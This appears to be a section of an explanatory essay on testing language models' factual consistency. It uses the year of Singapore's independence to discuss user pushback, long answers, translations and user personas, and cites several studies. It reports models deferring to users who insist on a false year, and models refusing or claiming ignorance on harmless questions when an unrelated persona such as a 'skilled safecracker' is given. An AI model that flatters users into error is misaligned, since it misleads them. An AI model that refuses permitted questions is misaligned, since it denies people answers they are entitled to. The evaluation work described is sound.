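For Singapore, the choice of false year matters because British rule ended in 1963. A user who insists on that year is partly right, and a model that replies "British rule ended in 1963, but Singapore became a separate country in 1965" is still giving the correct year. The tester can repeat the conversation with 1966, which is wrong on any reading. A model that accepts 1963 but rejects 1966 is probably confusing two events, whereas one that accepts both is deferring to the user.

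The test should also include true corrections from the user. *Knowledge After Collapse* tried a policy that asked the model again in fresh conversations whenever its answer changed, and returned an answer only if two wordings agreed. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of true corrections, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations also removed the user's evidence.

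### The same fact inside a longer answer

Someone writing a short history might ask in one message when Singapore became self-governing, when it joined Malaysia, why the two governments quarrelled, when Singapore became independent and when it joined the United Nations. The model then has to give the year of independence along with four other answers.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this format with 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked 16 models, with one to 12 billion weights, for five facts about each topic, first separately and then in a single long query. Nearly every model got more facts right when asked for them separately. For almost all the models, 73% to 78% of the facts got the same grade both ways, including facts that were wrong both times.

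A second score, the share of facts a model got right in both formats minus the share it got wrong in both, ranged from −0.51 to −0.01. A model with a score of −0.01 and 75% agreement would get 37% of the facts right in both formats, 38% wrong in both and 25% right in only one. If it did at least as well on separate questions as in long answers, it would also get right in its long answers between 60% and 75% of the facts it got right separately.

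Accuracy also fell with a fact's place in the long query, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing burden of handling several requests. But a language model wrote the queries from Wikipedia articles, and it may have tended to put the best-known facts first. Asking for the same facts separately and comparing accuracy at each position would show how much of the decline comes from the order.

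The finding of "momentum" has a similar problem. After four correct facts in a row, the fifth was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 30%. But half of the topics came from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed, so four correct facts in a row were probably about a familiar topic, and the model might have got the fifth right even without the first four.

The researchers also switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to see which ones an answer depended on. For facts the models got right both ways, the sets of components behind the two answers overlapped slightly more (0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for facts they got right only one way (0.272). This fits the idea that a long query can lead a model to retrieve a fact by a different route, although the difference is small.

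For Singapore, the tester could keep the same five requests and move the one for the year of independence from first to last. If the model gave the correct year when that request came first and a wrong year when it came last, that would be much clearer evidence that position matters than an average over different facts.

The one real long answer about this event is LLMpedia's *Independence of Singapore 1965*, an encyclopedia article that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. It carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The article correctly dates the separation to 9 August 1965 and says that Singapore had joined Malaysia by 1963. However, the title already contains the year, so only the day and month are evidence of recall. The article also says that Singapore's Legislative Assembly debated the separation agreement, which doesn't fit the secret negotiations in August 1965. An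 answer can therefore give the correct date and still give a doubtful account of how the separation happened, but one article can't show how often this occurs.

### Other languages

English is one of Singapore's four official languages, and a model that passes in English may do worse in Malay, Mandarin or Tamil. An early study, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022), translated the ParaRel patterns into 45 other languages and tested two multilingual relatives of BERT. One of them, mBERT, gave matching answers to 53% of the pattern pairs in English, while both models averaged 43% across languages.

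Accuracy matters here too, because matching answers can be wrong. In Japanese, mBERT's answers matched 52% of the time, almost as often as in English, but only 15% were correct. Part of the agreement came from repeating the same common wrong word. Small details of the text also affected agreement. In simplified Chinese, removing the final full stop raised it from 46% to 51%.

Fierro and Søgaard's results hardly changed after they corrected translation errors, which were an obvious possible cause. Native speakers reviewed samples in 11 languages, judged about 16% of the patterns wrong and amended another 20%. The corrections improved the results by only one or two percentage points in a couple of languages.

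The accuracy of newer models still varies between languages. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola reworded 1,000 factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. The largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, answered 47.0% correctly in English, 36.0% in Chinese and 32.9% in Japanese. The version with four billion weights scored much lower in English, at 28.4%, but about the same in Chinese, at 36.4%.

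This result is surprising, and the wordings may partly explain it. The questions were originally in English, and a language model produced the versions in other languages. People checked samples only in English and Italian. They judged about 95% of those samples equivalent, but that is weak evidence about the Chinese versions. Campese and Lauriola also measured agreement by how similar the answers were, a method no better suited to comparing years here than it was in the work of Rabinovich and colleagues.

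The table gives possible translations of the base question. A native speaker of each language should check them before use, preferably someone who knows the history.

| Language | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | Pada tahun berapakah Singapura menjadi sebuah negara merdeka? | *Merdeka* also recalls the celebrations of 1959 and August 1963, and Malaya's independence in 1957 |
| Mandarin | 新加坡在哪一年成为独立国家？ | *Dúlì* (独立), "independence", can refer to leaving Britain or leaving Malaysia if "country" is missing |
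| Tamil | சிங்கப்பூர் எந்த ஆண்டில் சுதந்திர நாடானது? | *Sutantiram*, "freedom" or "independence", may suggest freedom from colonial rule |

All three versions ask when Singapore became an independent country, and the word for "country" largely makes clear which event they mean. A shorter Malay question, "Bilakah Singapura merdeka?", which omits that word, is at least as ambiguous as "When did Singapore gain independence?" In Tamil, *tani nāṭu*, "separate country", might be a safer choice.

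A wrong answer in one language can come from the translation, a gap in what the model learned in that language, or the grader. For example, a program that looks for "1965" would miss the Chinese form 一九六五年. The tester can check the translation by asking the usual follow-up questions about 1963 and 1965 in the same language.

### Other speakers

People often mention who they are before they ask something, and these details should not change the year a model gives for Singapore's independence. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a description of the user before factual questions from five benchmarks. Some descriptions suited the question, while others came at random from a large collection and had nothing to do with it.

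The effect of an unrelated description varied greatly between models. On TriviaQA, it lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3 from 87.6% to 60.0%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 93.3%. On SimpleQA, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 22.2% to 19.7%. As with rewording, average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

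Some user descriptions lowered accuracy even for a model that was unaffected by random ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5% on SimpleQA without a description, 16.0% when the user was described as a sceptic who demanded evidence, and 14.5% when the user was described as someone who believed everything. Someone who demands primary sources before accepting a claim is arguably asking for a more cautious answer, so part of the drop may be a reasonable response to that request.

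Many of the failures were refusals rather than false answers. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know the answer, and in 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. A case could fall into more than one category. One model wouldn't tell a "skilled safecracker" which country calls its parliament the Vouli, but answered Greece without the description.

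A short instruction prevented much of this. The figures above come from runs with a system prompt that told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. Without that prompt, unrelated descriptions changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's SimpleQA accuracy by 22% of its original value, compared with 0.3% when the prompt was included. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer ones in the study were generally steadier, so the largest drops probably don't represent current systems.

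The tester could put "I am an orthodontist", "I am a Malaysian schoolteacher" and "I am twelve years old" before the same wording of the Singapore question. None of these statements is a reason to change the year. The tester should count refusals separately from wrong years, because referring the orthodontist to a historian is a different fault from giving the Malaysian teacher the answer 1963.
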